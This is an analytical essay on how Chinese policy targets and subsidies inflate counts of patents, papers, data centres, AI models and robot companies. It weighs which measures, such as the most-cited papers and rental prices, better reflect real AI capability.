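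The new indicator counts patents that owners currently hold, so a patent drops out when its owner stops paying the renewal fees. The indicator is therefore more expensive to inflate than a count of applications. But an invention patent can qualify as "high-value" in several ways, some of which have little to do with its value.

The State Council's current plan accepts a patent that meets any one of four conditions, according to National Law Review's *China's State Council Releases 15th Five-Year Plan for Intellectual Property Protection* (2026):

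- **Industry.** The patent belongs to a "strategic emerging industry", such as new energy or next-generation information technology.
- **Foreign protection.** The same invention has a patent abroad.
- **Age.** The owner has kept the patent in force for more than 10 years.
- **Awards.** The invention has won a national science and technology award or a China Patent Award.

The first condition is the weakest, because a trivial software patent can count as high-value for its field alone, as long as an examiner grants it. China IP Law Update's *CNIPA July 2026 Press Conference* (2026) reports that over 70% of all high-value patents are in strategic industries. At the end of 2025 China had 16 high-value patents per 10,000 people, so fewer than 5 of the 16 were outside those industries. Some of the patents in strategic industries would also meet a second condition, but CNIPA's figures don't show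 how many.

An applicant who describes an ordinary invention as AI might help a city reach its target. Cities can also pay renewal fees or subsidise applications abroad. Awards are the hardest to inflate because organisers give out a limited number.

In 2026 the government removed a fifth condition, which had counted patents used as security for large loans. The reason is unclear, but a city could have met the condition by encouraging a state-owned bank to lend.

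The number of high-value patents per 10,000 people has risen quickly. In Shanghai it went from 29.6 to 65 in five years, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai doubles high-value patents from 2021 to 2025* (2026). Nationally, it exceeded the 2025 target by a third, and at the pace of early 2026 it would pass the 2030 target before the end of 2029. The rise could reflect better inventions, growth in the favoured industries or new labels for old work, and the total alone doesn't show which.

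### Who leads in AI patents?

Press accounts put China's share of the world's AI patents at either 69.7% or 74.2%. The current figure is 74.2%, from Stanford HAI's 2026 index, while 69.7% was the previous edition's figure for 2023. The 2026 index gives two patent counts for the United States, 15,290 in the text and 15,920 in a chart. Only the chart's count matches the stated US share of 12.1%.

| Measure of AI patents | China | United States |
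|---|---|---|
| Share of patents granted in 2024 | 74.2% | 12.1% |
| Patents granted in 2024 per 100,000 people | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Share of citations received, 2010–2024 | 29.8% | 51.9% |
| Patents still uncited after 10 years | 44% | 19% |

China leads the United States in patents by 6 to 1 in total but by 1.5 to 1 per person. South Korea has a higher per-person rate than either, at 14.3. The United States leads in citations.

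The totals also depend on what counts as an AI patent. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found that only about 40% of the patents the US patent office's own software labelled as AI were AI patents, and that the software missed more than 60% of the true ones. They trained a new classifier on hand-labelled examples. In tests, 97% of the patents it labelled as AI were AI patents, and it found 91% of the true ones. The examples were chosen as clear cases, so the classifier is probably less accurate on borderline patents.

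Fang and colleagues' classifier identified 651,630 AI patents among Chinese invention patents granted from 2010 to 2023, and 876,668 among US patents granted from 1976 to 2023. By this measure too, China has overtaken the United States in annual totals. But they found that AI had come to account for a broadly similar share of patents in both countries. China's lead in AI patents therefore largely reflects its lead in patents overall, which targets and subsidies helped to create.

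### The bias in citations

American patents cite more earlier work, partly because US applicants must tell the examiner about relevant inventions they know of. Inventors everywhere also tend to cite patents from their own country. Together, these factors can give American patents a lead in citations even if patents from other countries are equally good.

Suppose the United States and China each have 1,000 patents of the same quality. Each American patent cites 20 others and each Chinese patent cites 5. In both countries, 80% of citations go to domestic patents and the rest go to the other country's. American patents then receive 17,000 citations, or 68% of the total, and Chinese patents receive 8,000.

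China's patents are also newer on average, so they have had less time to collect citations. The table accounts for this by comparing the uncited share among patents of the same age, and China's share is still much higher. Part of that gap is probably real, although the difference in citation habits also affects it.

Citations between the United States and China are also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI reports that US filings often cite Chinese AI patents, while Chinese filings cite American ones far less. But Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI inventors depend more on American work than the reverse. Stanford HAI's result may be due to the long citation lists in US patents, which would raise the raw number of citations to Chinese patents.

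### The bias in foreign filings

Applying for a patent abroad costs more than applying at home, and a foreign examiner reviews the invention, so researchers often use foreign filings as a sign of quality. However, this measure misses companies that sell only in China.

Political tensions have made foreign patent filings a less reliable measure of Chinese capability. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) estimates that US technology restrictions reduced Chinese patent applications in the United States by 9–40%, compared with applications to the European and world patent bodies. The restrictions target advanced technology, so the decline may be largest in the fields that matter most for AI. An analyst who relied on US filings could mistake the decline for a loss of ability.

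Chinese policy encourages foreign filings, which makes them a less useful check on China's patent count than when nobody rewarded them. The 2010 patent strategy aimed to double applications abroad, and since 2021 a foreign patent has been one way to qualify as high-value. Shanghai's annual filings under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, the usual route to patents in several countries, rose from 3,558 in 2021 to 7,446 in 2025. The city announced this increase alongside its high-value total.

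### What investors pay for

Share prices provide the strongest evidence against treating Chinese AI patents as junk. Fang and colleagues measured how much companies' share prices moved when their patents became public. In both countries, investors valued AI patents more highly than other patents.

The result covers only listed companies, which leaves out universities and most start-ups. Investors might have been responding to the AI label, or to the tax breaks and state support that a patent can bring. Even if AI patents are worth more than other Chinese patents, the average value of both could be low.

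Fang and colleagues studied citations to patents from universities and state-owned enterprises, which have no share price reaction to measure or are often assumed to file for administrative reasons. They found that private Chinese companies were more likely to cite these patents than patents from other private companies. Boeing and colleagues likewise found that patents from state-owned enterprises and universities had more influence than average on the later direction of Chinese technology. State involvement is therefore a poor reason to discount a particular patent, although the total number of patents should still be discounted because of state targets.

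## What publication records show about paper quotas

Chinese universities have paid for research papers much as local governments paid for patents, and China now publishes more AI papers than any other country. These rewards make the number of papers a poor guide to the quality of Chinese AI research. Citation counts are a better guide, but they overstate that quality because Chinese researchers cite one another unusually often. Even so, the known distortions are too small to account for all of China's large and probably growing share of the most-cited AI papers.

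### What a paper was worth

The physics department at Nanjing University introduced the first cash bonus for papers around 1990. It paid $25 for each paper in the Web of Science, an international database of research. The university then led China in these papers for seven years in a row, and other universities copied the bonus.

In *Publish or impoverish* (2017), Quan, Chen and Shu collected 168 bonus policies from 100 universities and found rewards of $30 to $165,000 for a single paper. In the table of average rewards below, "elite" universities are the 39 in Project 985, a national programme to build world-class universities. "Ordinary" universities belong to neither Project 985 nor the larger, lower-tier programme.

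| Journal | All universities, 2008 | All universities, 2016 | Elite, 2016 | Ordinary, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 | $38,846 | $63,187 |
| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 | $2,704 | $5,488 |
| *PLOS One* | $1,096 | $984 | $401 | $1,661 |
| *LIBRI*, a low-ranked library science journal | $650 | $484 | $216 | $642 |

Quan and colleagues put an average professor's salary at about $8,600 a year and a new professor's at $3,100. These salary figures predate the 2016 bonuses and are adjusted for local prices, so the comparison is rough. The average bonus for a *Nature* paper was worth about five years of an average professor's salary. At an ordinary university, the bonus for a paper in *PLOS One*, a far less selective journal, was more than half of a new professor's annual salary.

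Thirty-one of the policies paid the same amount for every paper, regardless of the journal. Leading universities moved away from this approach. Zhejiang University paid $600 for a *PLOS One* paper under its 2008 rules and nothing under its 2015 rules, while its reward for a *Nature* paper rose from $30,000 to $45,000. Ordinary universities issued 60% of the flat-rate policies, so the pressure to publish many papers was probably weaker at the universities that do the most advanced AI research.

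A bonus can distort research without any fraud. One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of the bonuses the university paid between 2004 and 2009. The professor's laboratory kept finding new crystal structures and reporting them to the same journal, and this paid better than a long project with an uncertain result.

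*China's Research Evaluation Reform* (Shu, Liu and Larivière, 2022) describes how papers in the Science Citation Index, part of the Web of Science, became a requirement for doctorates, hiring, promotion and research funding in China. Universities also needed these papers to climb the rankings and to enter the national programmes that fund elite institutions. Many Chinese academics supported the system because they thought counting papers was fairer than peer review, which personal relationships could influence.

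It is unclear how much of the growth in papers came from these rewards. Quan and colleagues did not test whether universities that paid more also published more. China's research spending rose about 34-fold between 1995 and 2013, while its indexed papers rose about 18-fold, so larger budgets could explain much of the increase.

### Buying a paper

Researchers who need a paper but can't produce one can buy one from a paper mill, a business that sells fabricated or ghostwritten research. Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the watchdog Retraction Watch, blames career incentives and calls the trade "literally organized crime" in Sami's *Behind China's retractions, a paper-mill economy built on incentives*. As with filing a worthless patent, buying a paper makes financial and career sense if the bonus and promotion outweigh the mill's fee and the risk of punishment.

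In July 2026 the National Health Commission reported on hospital staff who had bought experimental data or paid a paper mill to write and submit their papers. The commission's next notice, in November, covered 12 more cases. In one, a doctor in Dalian had bought a breast cancer paper that appeared in 2017. The hospital took back the award and prize money the paper had earned, and barred the doctor from promotion for six years and from state-funded research for ten.

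China's share of retractions is roughly three times what its output would predict. *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) attributes 52.5% of the author affiliations on retracted papers to China, although Chinese organisations produced about 16.5% of the ten publishers' output.

Most of this problem may lie outside AI. *The Landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (2025) examined a branch of genetics that has attracted many paper mills. Hospitals and other healthcare institutions accounted for 97.5% of China's retracted papers in the field, compared with 44.6% of America's. Worldwide, publishers had retracted about 3% of papers from healthcare institutions and 0.3% of papers from everyone else.

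A tenfold difference within one field suggests that demand for fake papers depends heavily on a profession's rules. Doctors often need papers for promotion but have little time for research. The study can't show what share of AI papers are fake, but China's overall retraction rate is a poor estimate of that share. AI papers from hospitals, such as those on reading medical scans, may be the most likely to be fake.

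### The ban on counting papers

Reform of this system began with the COVID-19 pandemic. Chinese scientists published early findings about the virus in international journals, and the public was angry that local doctors had not heard about them first. In February 2020 the science and education ministries issued two documents. The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (2020) describes them as a set of guidelines and a more detailed trial policy.

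Chinese ministries told institutions to stop paying bonuses for papers and not to hire or promote people based solely on how many papers or citations they had, according to Nature Index's *China bans cash rewards for publishing papers* (2020). They also wanted researchers to publish at least a third of their papers in Chinese journals.

Early compliance was weak. Shu and colleagues found that 15 of China's 31 provincial-level governments simply forwarded the documents over the following year. The other 16 wrote their own versions but proposed no alternative way to evaluate research. Some universities replaced the cash with points for each paper and converted the points into salary at the end of the year.

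Large bonuses still existed four years later. *1m yuan rewards for papers in top journal spark debate* (Zou, June 2024) reported that two teams had each received 1 million yuan for a paper in *Nature*. A recent PhD graduate told China Daily that papers were "still widely used in getting funds and higher professional titles".

China Daily (2026) reported in April that some universities, including Tsinghua, had relaxed their recruitment and evaluation criteria and no longer looked only at publication counts. It did not report how many had done so.

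For projects funded since 2025, the National Natural Science Foundation of China also requires at least 20% of representative papers to appear in domestic journals. This new quota could hide research from outsiders. Stanford HAI's AI Index counts only English-language publications, so if AI researchers moved some papers to Chinese-language journals, China's measured share would fall even if their work had not changed.

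The reform has not reduced the number of papers. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that China's output in Scopus, another research database, grew from about 604,000 publications in 2018 to 1.31 million in 2025. The paper gives the increase as 54%, but these figures imply 117%. Citations to Chinese papers without foreign co-authors rose from 15% below the world average to about 1% above it. That could mean the research improved, or that there were more Chinese papers to cite it.

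Retractions can't yet show whether misconduct fell, because journals often take years to retract a paper and stricter checks uncover more old cases. *The impact of "Five No's for Publication" on academic misconduct* (2023) studied an earlier rule, a 2015 ban on practices such as ghostwriting, and found fewer retractions for misconduct among Chinese papers published after it. However, journals had also had less time to retract those papers, which weakens the evidence that the ban reduced misconduct.

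### How often Chinese scientists cite each other

Citations should be harder to inflate than papers because other researchers have to supply them, but researchers in the same country may cite a paper to please a colleague or a future reviewer.

Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this home bias using 3.75 million articles from 461 leading journals in 20 scientific fields, published between 2000 and 2021. They traced 202 million citations to these articles from papers of any standing. A large country will naturally receive many citations from home, so they subtracted the share that its size would predict:

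home bias = share of a country's citations that come from home − its share of the world's papers

China received 57.2% of its citations from within the country. Its home bias was 42.3 percentage points, the largest of any major country, compared with 15.9 for the United States. China also had the largest home bias in 18 of the 20 fields. Its overall bias was already 28.5 points in 2000 and kept rising.

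Qiu and colleagues then reduced each country's home citations to the number expected from its size, which is equivalent to multiplying its total citations by (1 − home bias). This adjustment cuts China's citations from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million and moves the country from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

The researchers did not test what causes the bias or study paper quotas. They suspect a cause specific to Chinese research, possibly the influence of powerful senior scientists, because China's exports show no unusual home bias. They accept that Chinese science has grown rapidly, but present the result as a reason for less alarm about China overtaking the West in science.

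### Is the bias growing or shrinking?

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year later. In *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*, Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) randomly shuffled the citations among about 45 million papers, keeping publication years and each paper's number of citations fixed. They divided the actual share of home citations by the share in the shuffled data. China's ratio was low compared with other major countries and had been falling.

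Much of the disagreement arises because one study subtracts and the other divides. The table applies both methods to the figures from Qiu and colleagues.

| Country | Home citations | Expected from size | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57.2% | 14.9% | 42.3 points | 3.8 |
| United States | 37.1% | 21.2% | 15.9 points | 1.8 |
| India | 26.8% | 3.6% | 23.2 points | 7.4 |
| Iran | 24.8% | 1.6% | 23.2 points | 15.5 |

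China has the largest difference, but its ratio is well below India's and Iran's. The two measures can also move in opposite directions over time. If a country's share of the world's papers grows from 5% to 20% and its home citations grow from 35% to 60%, the difference rises from 30 to 40 percentage points, while the ratio falls from 7 to 3.

The difference is better for correcting citation totals because it gives the share of a country's citations that its size can't explain. That share doesn't necessarily shrink when the ratio falls. Deng and colleagues found that home citations make up more than half of China's total and are still rising.

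Their method does handle time better. Most Chinese papers are recent, so most of the papers that could cite them date from years when China's share of world output was well above its 14.9% average. Qiu and colleagues' headline figure is therefore probably too high. If the right expected share were 25%, China's home bias would be about 32 points, still roughly twice the American figure.

Removing all the excess home citations may also be too harsh. Deng and colleagues point out that researchers in a country that leads a field have good reason to cite work from home. Foreign researchers may also overlook good Chinese work. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay found that American chemists cited Chinese papers 28% less than papers of similar quality from other countries.

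### Which AI measures hold up?

China's lead over the United States in AI research shrinks as the measure becomes more selective, and the United States is still slightly ahead among the most-cited papers. The figures below are from Stanford HAI, except for the corrected citations, which adjust the AI totals using the home bias from *Paper tiger?*.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
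| Share of AI publications, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Share of AI citations after correcting for home bias | About 12% | About 11% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2021 | 33 | 64 |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |

The publication total is the weakest measure, because paper bonuses and career rules reward it directly. It is also incomplete, since Stanford HAI could not identify a country for 39% of the roughly 258,000 AI publications in 2024. Among the publications it could place, China's share was about 29% and America's 12%.

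Citations are more informative than paper counts, but correcting them for home bias, the tendency of researchers to cite work from their own country, nearly eliminates China's lead. The corrected shares are only an illustration, since the home bias figures cover 20 fields of science and the bias in AI may differ.

Conference papers could be a better guide than total publications. AI researchers publish much of their best work at selective conferences such as NeurIPS. Most of the bonus policies that Quan and colleagues collected set rewards by a journal's rank, so they probably inflated journal counts more than conference counts. However, Stanford HAI does not break down the 62,000 conference papers it counted by country, and that total includes minor conferences.

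The list of the 100 most-cited papers is the publication measure least distorted by paper quotas. A university can increase its output by paying for hundreds of weak papers, but few of them will make the list. The list is still subject to home bias. Deng and colleagues cite a Japanese government study in which 62% of the citations to China's most-cited papers (the top 10%) came from within China, compared with 24% for the United States.

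A list of 100 is also small enough for chance to matter. China's count was 33, 34 and 34 before it reached 41, and a rise of seven in one year could easily be luck. Australia's count rose from 2 to 14 in the same year. The American decline, from 64 to 46 over three years, is harder to attribute to chance. A paper with authors from several countries counts once for each country, so some of the 41 Chinese papers may also be among the 46 American ones.

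Even if a severe correction for home bias removed 42% of China's places on the 2024 list, China would still have about 24 papers, while no other country or territory except the United States had more than 15. Qiu and colleagues found that China's share of articles in leading computer science journals rose from 2.4% in 2000 to 42.5% in 2021. Bonuses may have encouraged researchers to submit to those journals, but the papers still had to pass international peer review. High-end Chinese AI research has therefore almost certainly grown a great deal, even if much of the increase in total papers is worth little.

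The most-cited papers are a less reliable guide to who can build the best AI systems. Industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2021 and six in 2024, although companies produced more than 90% of notable AI models in 2025. The American decline may be partly because companies now publish less of their best work. A company that keeps its methods secret can disappear from the list while its models keep improving.

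## Case reports of projects built to meet a policy target

Patent and paper counts can show that a rewarded number no longer reflects quality across a whole country. Reports on individual projects can show how this happened in a particular place, which the counts rarely do. In most of the cases below, the announced project was far larger than what anyone built or used. Yet China's computing power and language models improved a great deal during the same rushes that produced the waste.

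### A chip plant in Wuhan

In the 2010s China's central government wanted advanced chips made at home, and local governments competed to host the factories. In 2017 a district of Wuhan backed a new company, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing. The company announced an investment of 128 billion yuan, almost as much as the national Big Fund raised in its first phase. It planned to make more advanced chips than any Chinese-owned factory was then producing.

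Outsiders had some reason to believe in the company. In 2019 it hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, as chief executive. That December it celebrated the arrival of a lithography machine, which prints circuits onto chips, from the Dutch manufacturer ASML. But the factory was unfinished, and within weeks the company had pledged the machine to a bank as security for a loan.

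In July 2020 the district government revealed in an investment report that the project was badly short of money and could stall. The district took over the company that November, and in early 2021 the company, which had not started production, told its staff to leave. A respected engineer and a real machine were better evidence than a fundraising target, but neither showed that the company could pay for a factory.

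### Guizhou's big-data fund

Chen Min'er became governor of Guizhou, one of China's poorest provinces, in 2013. Wei and colleagues describe him as a protégé of Xi Jinping who could advance two of Xi's priorities there, reducing poverty and promoting technology. In 2016 Guiyang, the provincial capital, and a national insurance investment fund set up the Big Data Industry Fund. They expected it to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan.

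Beijing made Guizhou the first national experimental zone for big data, and by 2018 a new data exchange had more than 2,000 members. Apple, Tencent and Huawei stored data in the province. Guizhou had 23 key data centres in operation or under construction by 2022, eight of them very large, according to Fortune (2024).

The fund seems to have done nothing. Chen left for another post in July 2017, and Wei and colleagues searched Zero2IPO's database and found no investments by the fund up to 2021. They also write that the insurance fund contributed 20 to 30 billion yuan in the first two years, which is hard to reconcile with a fund that made no investments. Such a wide range looks more like a planned amount than an actual payment. The database may also have missed some deals.

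One interviewee blamed a lack of local customers. Guizhou's manufacturers had little use for big data, so most of the industry stored data for companies on the coast. More recently, The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* reports that the province has not made a profit on its data centres despite large subsidies.

An unprofitable data centre can still provide computing power to Huawei or Tencent. The data centres were therefore a better sign of capability than the fund, but most of that capability belonged to companies from elsewhere.

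### Five hundred data centres

The data-centre boom of 2023 and 2024 had numerical targets. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure*, from the industry ministry (MIIT), set annual computing power goals for 2023 to 2025. The 2025 goal for AI computing was 105 exaflops, or 105 billion billion calculations per second.

The China analyst Kendra Schaefer writes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional and national targets, often without regard to demand or local grid capacity. A project manager at a server company told Reuters (2025) that investors and local governments had expected public bodies and state-owned firms to be the customers.

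TechSpot reports that companies and governments announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had completed at least 150 by the end of 2024. Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, however, dates the 500 announcements to 2023 alone.

The totals that outsiders saw often combined completed centres with planned or unfinished ones. *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), by the American intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, counted centres that China had built together with those it had only announced. *Tech war* (Che, 2024) cites a government-backed consultancy's figure of more than 250 centres, which included those still under construction.

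Many of the finished centres had few customers. Four people told Reuters that utilisation was around 20 to 30%. Some remote centres also had slow connections, and many in the west had not met the government's 2025 target of delays of no more than 20 milliseconds. Others had a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips that was hard to combine into one service.

Reuters found 11 cancelled projects in procurement records for 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. The NDRC had begun a national review earlier in 2025. The NDRC barred local governments from small computing projects and planned to require new centres to have a customer and a minimum level of use. Xi publicly asked whether every province needed to go into AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

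### Four meanings of capacity

*Announced* capacity is what a government or company says it will build, and *installed* capacity is what is in place. *Usable* capacity can do the job a customer wants, which requires suitable chips, working software and a fast enough connection. *Used* capacity is doing that job. An invented province shows how far apart these can be:

| Type of capacity | AI chips | Share of announced |
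|---|---|---|
| Announced | 100,000 | 100% |
| Installed | 40,000 | 40% |
| Usable for training or running large models | 24,000 | 24% |
| Used, on average | 12,000 | 12% |

An analyst who relied on the announcement would overestimate the computing power in use by a factor of eight. The chips in use make up 30% of those installed, or 50% of those that are usable.

If demand rose until customers kept 90% of the usable chips busy, they would be using 21,600 chips, or 54% of those installed. Nearly half of the province's chips would be idle while customers struggled to find usable ones.

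National figures have the same problem when they combine existing and planned capacity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 Chinese data centres individually for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They put China's existing capacity at just over 24 gigawatts of power, with about 20 more due on known dates and another 30 or so announced. The total of about 74 gigawatts is well above the 56 they expect the United States to have at the end of 2026, but that US figure is more than twice China's existing capacity.

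These figures cover all data centres, not just those for AI. Everlyn and colleagues also note that published estimates of Chinese capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### Who measured the idle computers?

The best-known estimate of use, 20 to 30%, comes from Reuters' four unnamed sources. Reuters does not say which centres they meant or how they defined use. Wang gives the same range for many of the facilities, and The Strategist gives it for some of those in the west. Neither describes a separate measurement, so the three accounts may not be independent.

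Other figures measure different things:

| Figure | Origin | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | Four unnamed people, reported by Reuters | Use of data centres, not defined further |
| Under 5% | A state research centre, reported by Che | Activity of ordinary processors in privately held servers |
| 330 megawatts not yet used | The data-centre company VNET, reported by Sean | Power capacity available to future customers |

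The second figure is weak evidence about AI because most AI calculations run on graphics processors (GPUs). A server's ordinary processor can be nearly idle while its GPUs are heavily used.

The third, from *GDS Q3 2026* (Sean, 2026), partly reflects growth. Sean also reports that new halls at GDS, another large operator, take 12 months to fill. Suppose a company starts the year with full data centres and doubles its capacity at a steady pace by the end of the year. If each new hall fills evenly over 12 months, the new halls will then be half full on average, and the company as a whole 75% full. Growth alone can therefore explain some empty space, but not a utilisation rate of 20 to 30%.

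Chips can sit idle even after they are rented out. At a conference in November 2026, the data-centre executive Zheng Zheng proposed measuring three rates: the share of chips in racks, the share allocated to customers and the share doing productive work. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026) reports the proposal but gives no national figures for any of the three.

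Data centre use has also become a target. The Strategist reports that Beijing wants data centres to be at least 60% used, and doesn't want new large ones in cities where existing centres are below 50%. A centre can raise its rate of use by giving computing time away. Sixth Tone describes a new centre in Zhengzhou that was reportedly handing out free computing vouchers to local companies. Vouchers may help a good start-up, but they also make the rate of use a weaker sign of demand.

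### From glut to shortage

Rental prices are harder for a local government to inflate, and they suggest that the glut has eased, at least for advanced chips. TechSpot reports that monthly rent for an Nvidia H100 server fell from a peak of 180,000 yuan to 75,000. CFi.CN's market digest *AI算力持续短缺 算力租赁行业量价齐升* (2026) reports that the rent around Beijing rose from 65,000 yuan in June 2026 to 96,000 by November.

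As demand grew, Chinese AI models went from processing 100 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) a day in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion a day by March 2026. These official figures appear in a 2026 report on AI computing services by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank.

*China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) reports that advanced computing is scarce while less powerful equipment is underused because of incompatible software and poor coordination. Zheng adds that places with cheap power often lack customers, and that chips can be busy at peak hours but idle at other times.

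China's largest technology companies were short of chips even during the glut. China Securities Journal (2026) reported that Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, and was below plan, mainly because the company could not buy enough GPUs. Reuters reviewed 2024 procurement documents and found 24.7 billion yuan of state investment in data centres, ten times the 2023 figure but less than a third of Tencent's total capital spending in 2025.

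Idle local centres are therefore poor evidence of whether China's best AI developers have more computing power than they need or too little. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that ByteDance occupies about a fifth of China's data-centre capacity. They also report that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of GPUs from Western cloud providers. A map of data centres in China would omit those GPUs, even if it correctly showed which centres were in use.

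### The rush to build language models

The rush to develop language models after ChatGPT is a weaker example of a target distorting a number than the data centres are, because no ministry set a quota for models. State support for AI did, however, make it easier for new developers to raise money.

By mid-2023, outsiders could see that there were at least 130 models, but not how similar many of them were. The similarity became clear more through the market than through any audit, as prices collapsed and developers accepted lower valuations, changed business or closed. Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, called the rush "a significant waste of resources, particularly computing power". Baidu was competing with many of the newcomers, so Li had a stake in the matter.

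Wang names eight Chinese developers that are now finding customers abroad, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. If each accounted for one of the 130 models, they would make up about 6% of them. The list probably isn't complete, but it suggests that few of the original models needed to succeed for China to become a serious competitor. Direct tests of the surviving models are a much better guide to their quality than the original number of models.

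Press accounts of an AI bubble also often cite the roughly 80,000 Chinese AI companies that have closed or deregistered in the past two years. China had about 1.4 million AI companies by the keyword definition that Beraja and colleagues used. If the 80,000 come from a similarly broad group, fewer than 6% closed in two years. That rate would be unremarkable for small companies, and most of those that closed had probably never built a language model.

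### Humanoid robots

In November 2023, the industry ministry named humanoid robots as a potentially disruptive technology. Provinces and cities then published their own plans and set up funds for humanoid robots. The national plan for 2026 to 2030 also prioritises them, and the new scoring rules for guidance funds favour them.

Investors and manufacturers responded quickly. Within two years, more than 150 companies were making humanoid robots. In the first nine months of 2025, Chinese start-ups in embodied AI, the wider field of AI systems with physical bodies, raised about 50 billion yuan in 610 funding rounds. Wang's main example is Unitree, a Hangzhou company whose robots danced on the 2025 Spring Festival television gala. Private trades in its shares reportedly valued it at more than 15 billion yuan, and it later applied to list on the stock market at a target valuation of 42 billion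 yuan.

A robot needs good motors and balance to dance on television, but dancing doesn't show that it can do a job in an unfamiliar room. IDC, a market research company, provides more useful evidence, finding that the main buyers of robotic hands want them for humanoid robots, research, teaching and collecting data to train AI. Industrial uses are still exploratory.

IDC also expects Chinese companies to ship more than 85% of the roughly 25,000 robotic hands shipped worldwide in 2026, excluding hands that manufacturers make for their own robots. China therefore does lead in making the hardware, but the market is small and most customers are not yet using it for industrial work.

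The NDRC warned in November 2025 that too many companies were producing near-identical humanoid robots, and that this could crowd out research. The warning is evidence that companies are duplicating each other's products, but it doesn't show that the projects have failed. Unlike the Wuhan plant, the humanoid boom has no clear outcome yet, and demonstrations and funding rounds can't show whether manufacturers will want the robots in large numbers.

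### Dreame's local partners

Dreame, a Suzhou company, makes robot vacuum cleaners. Its main business is real. It leads sales in 30 countries, according to *Dreame, world's top robot vacuum maker, eyes Hong Kong IPO* (Stan, 2026). In June 2026 the company was worth $9.6 billion, was considering a Hong Kong listing and was developing a very fast sports car.

Dreame also had an industrial investment fund with a planned size of 20 billion yuan, to which local state investors contributed. The Chinese business news outlet Caixin (2026) reported in June that the fund had received 7 billion yuan, 35% of the planned total. The company had reportedly met its reinvestment requirements in 17 places.

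That month Dreame said it would concentrate on smart homes, outdoor equipment, transport and embodied AI, and keep its work on cars and chips only as a technical reserve. In a second report, Caixin asked how much local state funds had actually paid in, how they would protect their stakes, and how more than 100 projects would be managed and eventually sold.

Over the summer, a reporter visited the building in Suzhou where the car division works and found more than two-thirds of the desks on one floor empty, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robotic Vacuum Maker Dreame's Foray Into Auto Industry Stalls, Sources Say* (2026). In September, TechNode's *Dreame reportedly lost around 10,000 employees to departures and layoffs* (2026) cited a WeChat account as the source of that figure, which covered the three months to the end of August. Dreame said it had adjusted some exploratory projects and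 that its main operations were stable, according to TechNode's *Dreame narrows focus to four core businesses* (2026).

This evidence varies in quality. Empty desks on one floor could mean that staff had moved, and the figure of 10,000 comes from a single online account. The 7 billion yuan figure is firmer, but some of the money may have come from other investors, so we can't tell from it how much local governments stand to lose.

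If Dreame met its reinvestment requirements by opening one robotics subsidiary in each of the 17 places, a count of robotics companies would rise by 17. If Dreame later closed them, the count would fall by 17, with almost no loss of capability as long as the engineers had stayed in Suzhou.

### What a list of failures leaves out

Journalists wrote about the Wuhan plant because it collapsed. A plant of the same size that opened late and made ordinary chips would have attracted much less attention. Cases like these can therefore show how projects fall short of what was announced, but not how often this happens.

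Among 500 data-centre projects, a 10% failure rate would mean 50 failures, enough to supply reporters with examples for years, and a 60% rate would mean 300. Someone who had read about ten failures could not tell from them which rate was closer to the truth.

If the 100 or more cancelled data centres and the 150 or more completed ones were all on the list of 500 announced projects, between 20% and 70% of those projects failed. This range is rough because the figures come from different sources, projects unfinished at the end of 2024 may have opened later, and completed centres can stand idle.

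A better estimate would start with a list drawn up before the results were known. For example, researchers could take every data centre in the 2023 procurement records and check in 2026 whether it existed, which chips it contained and who was paying to use them. The national auditors' sample of 36 guidance funds, six of which had made no investments, is closer to this approach than any of the press reports.

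### How far does the electric-vehicle comparison go?

Wang argues that waste and progress are parts of the same process in Chinese industrial policy, and offers electric vehicles as a precedent. Subsidies, tax breaks and easily obtained production licences helped about 500 electric-vehicle companies start up between 2015 and 2019. In 2020 subsidies began to shrink and competition intensified, and roughly 400 of the companies closed. Price wars had forced the survivors to cut costs, which made them strong exporters. In 2025 the Chinese manufacturer BYD overtook Tesla as the world's largest seller of battery-electric cars, selling about 38% more.

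The number of companies was a poor guide to China's strength throughout. In 2019 it would have exaggerated that strength, since most of the companies would soon be gone. Over the next few years the number fell by 80% while the industry became more competitive. An analyst who treats AI company closures as a sign of decline could make the same mistake.

Part of the pattern has already appeared in AI, where Chinese developers cut their prices sharply and looked for customers abroad. In February 2026, Chinese models for the first time processed more tokens than American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. A month later, Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models.

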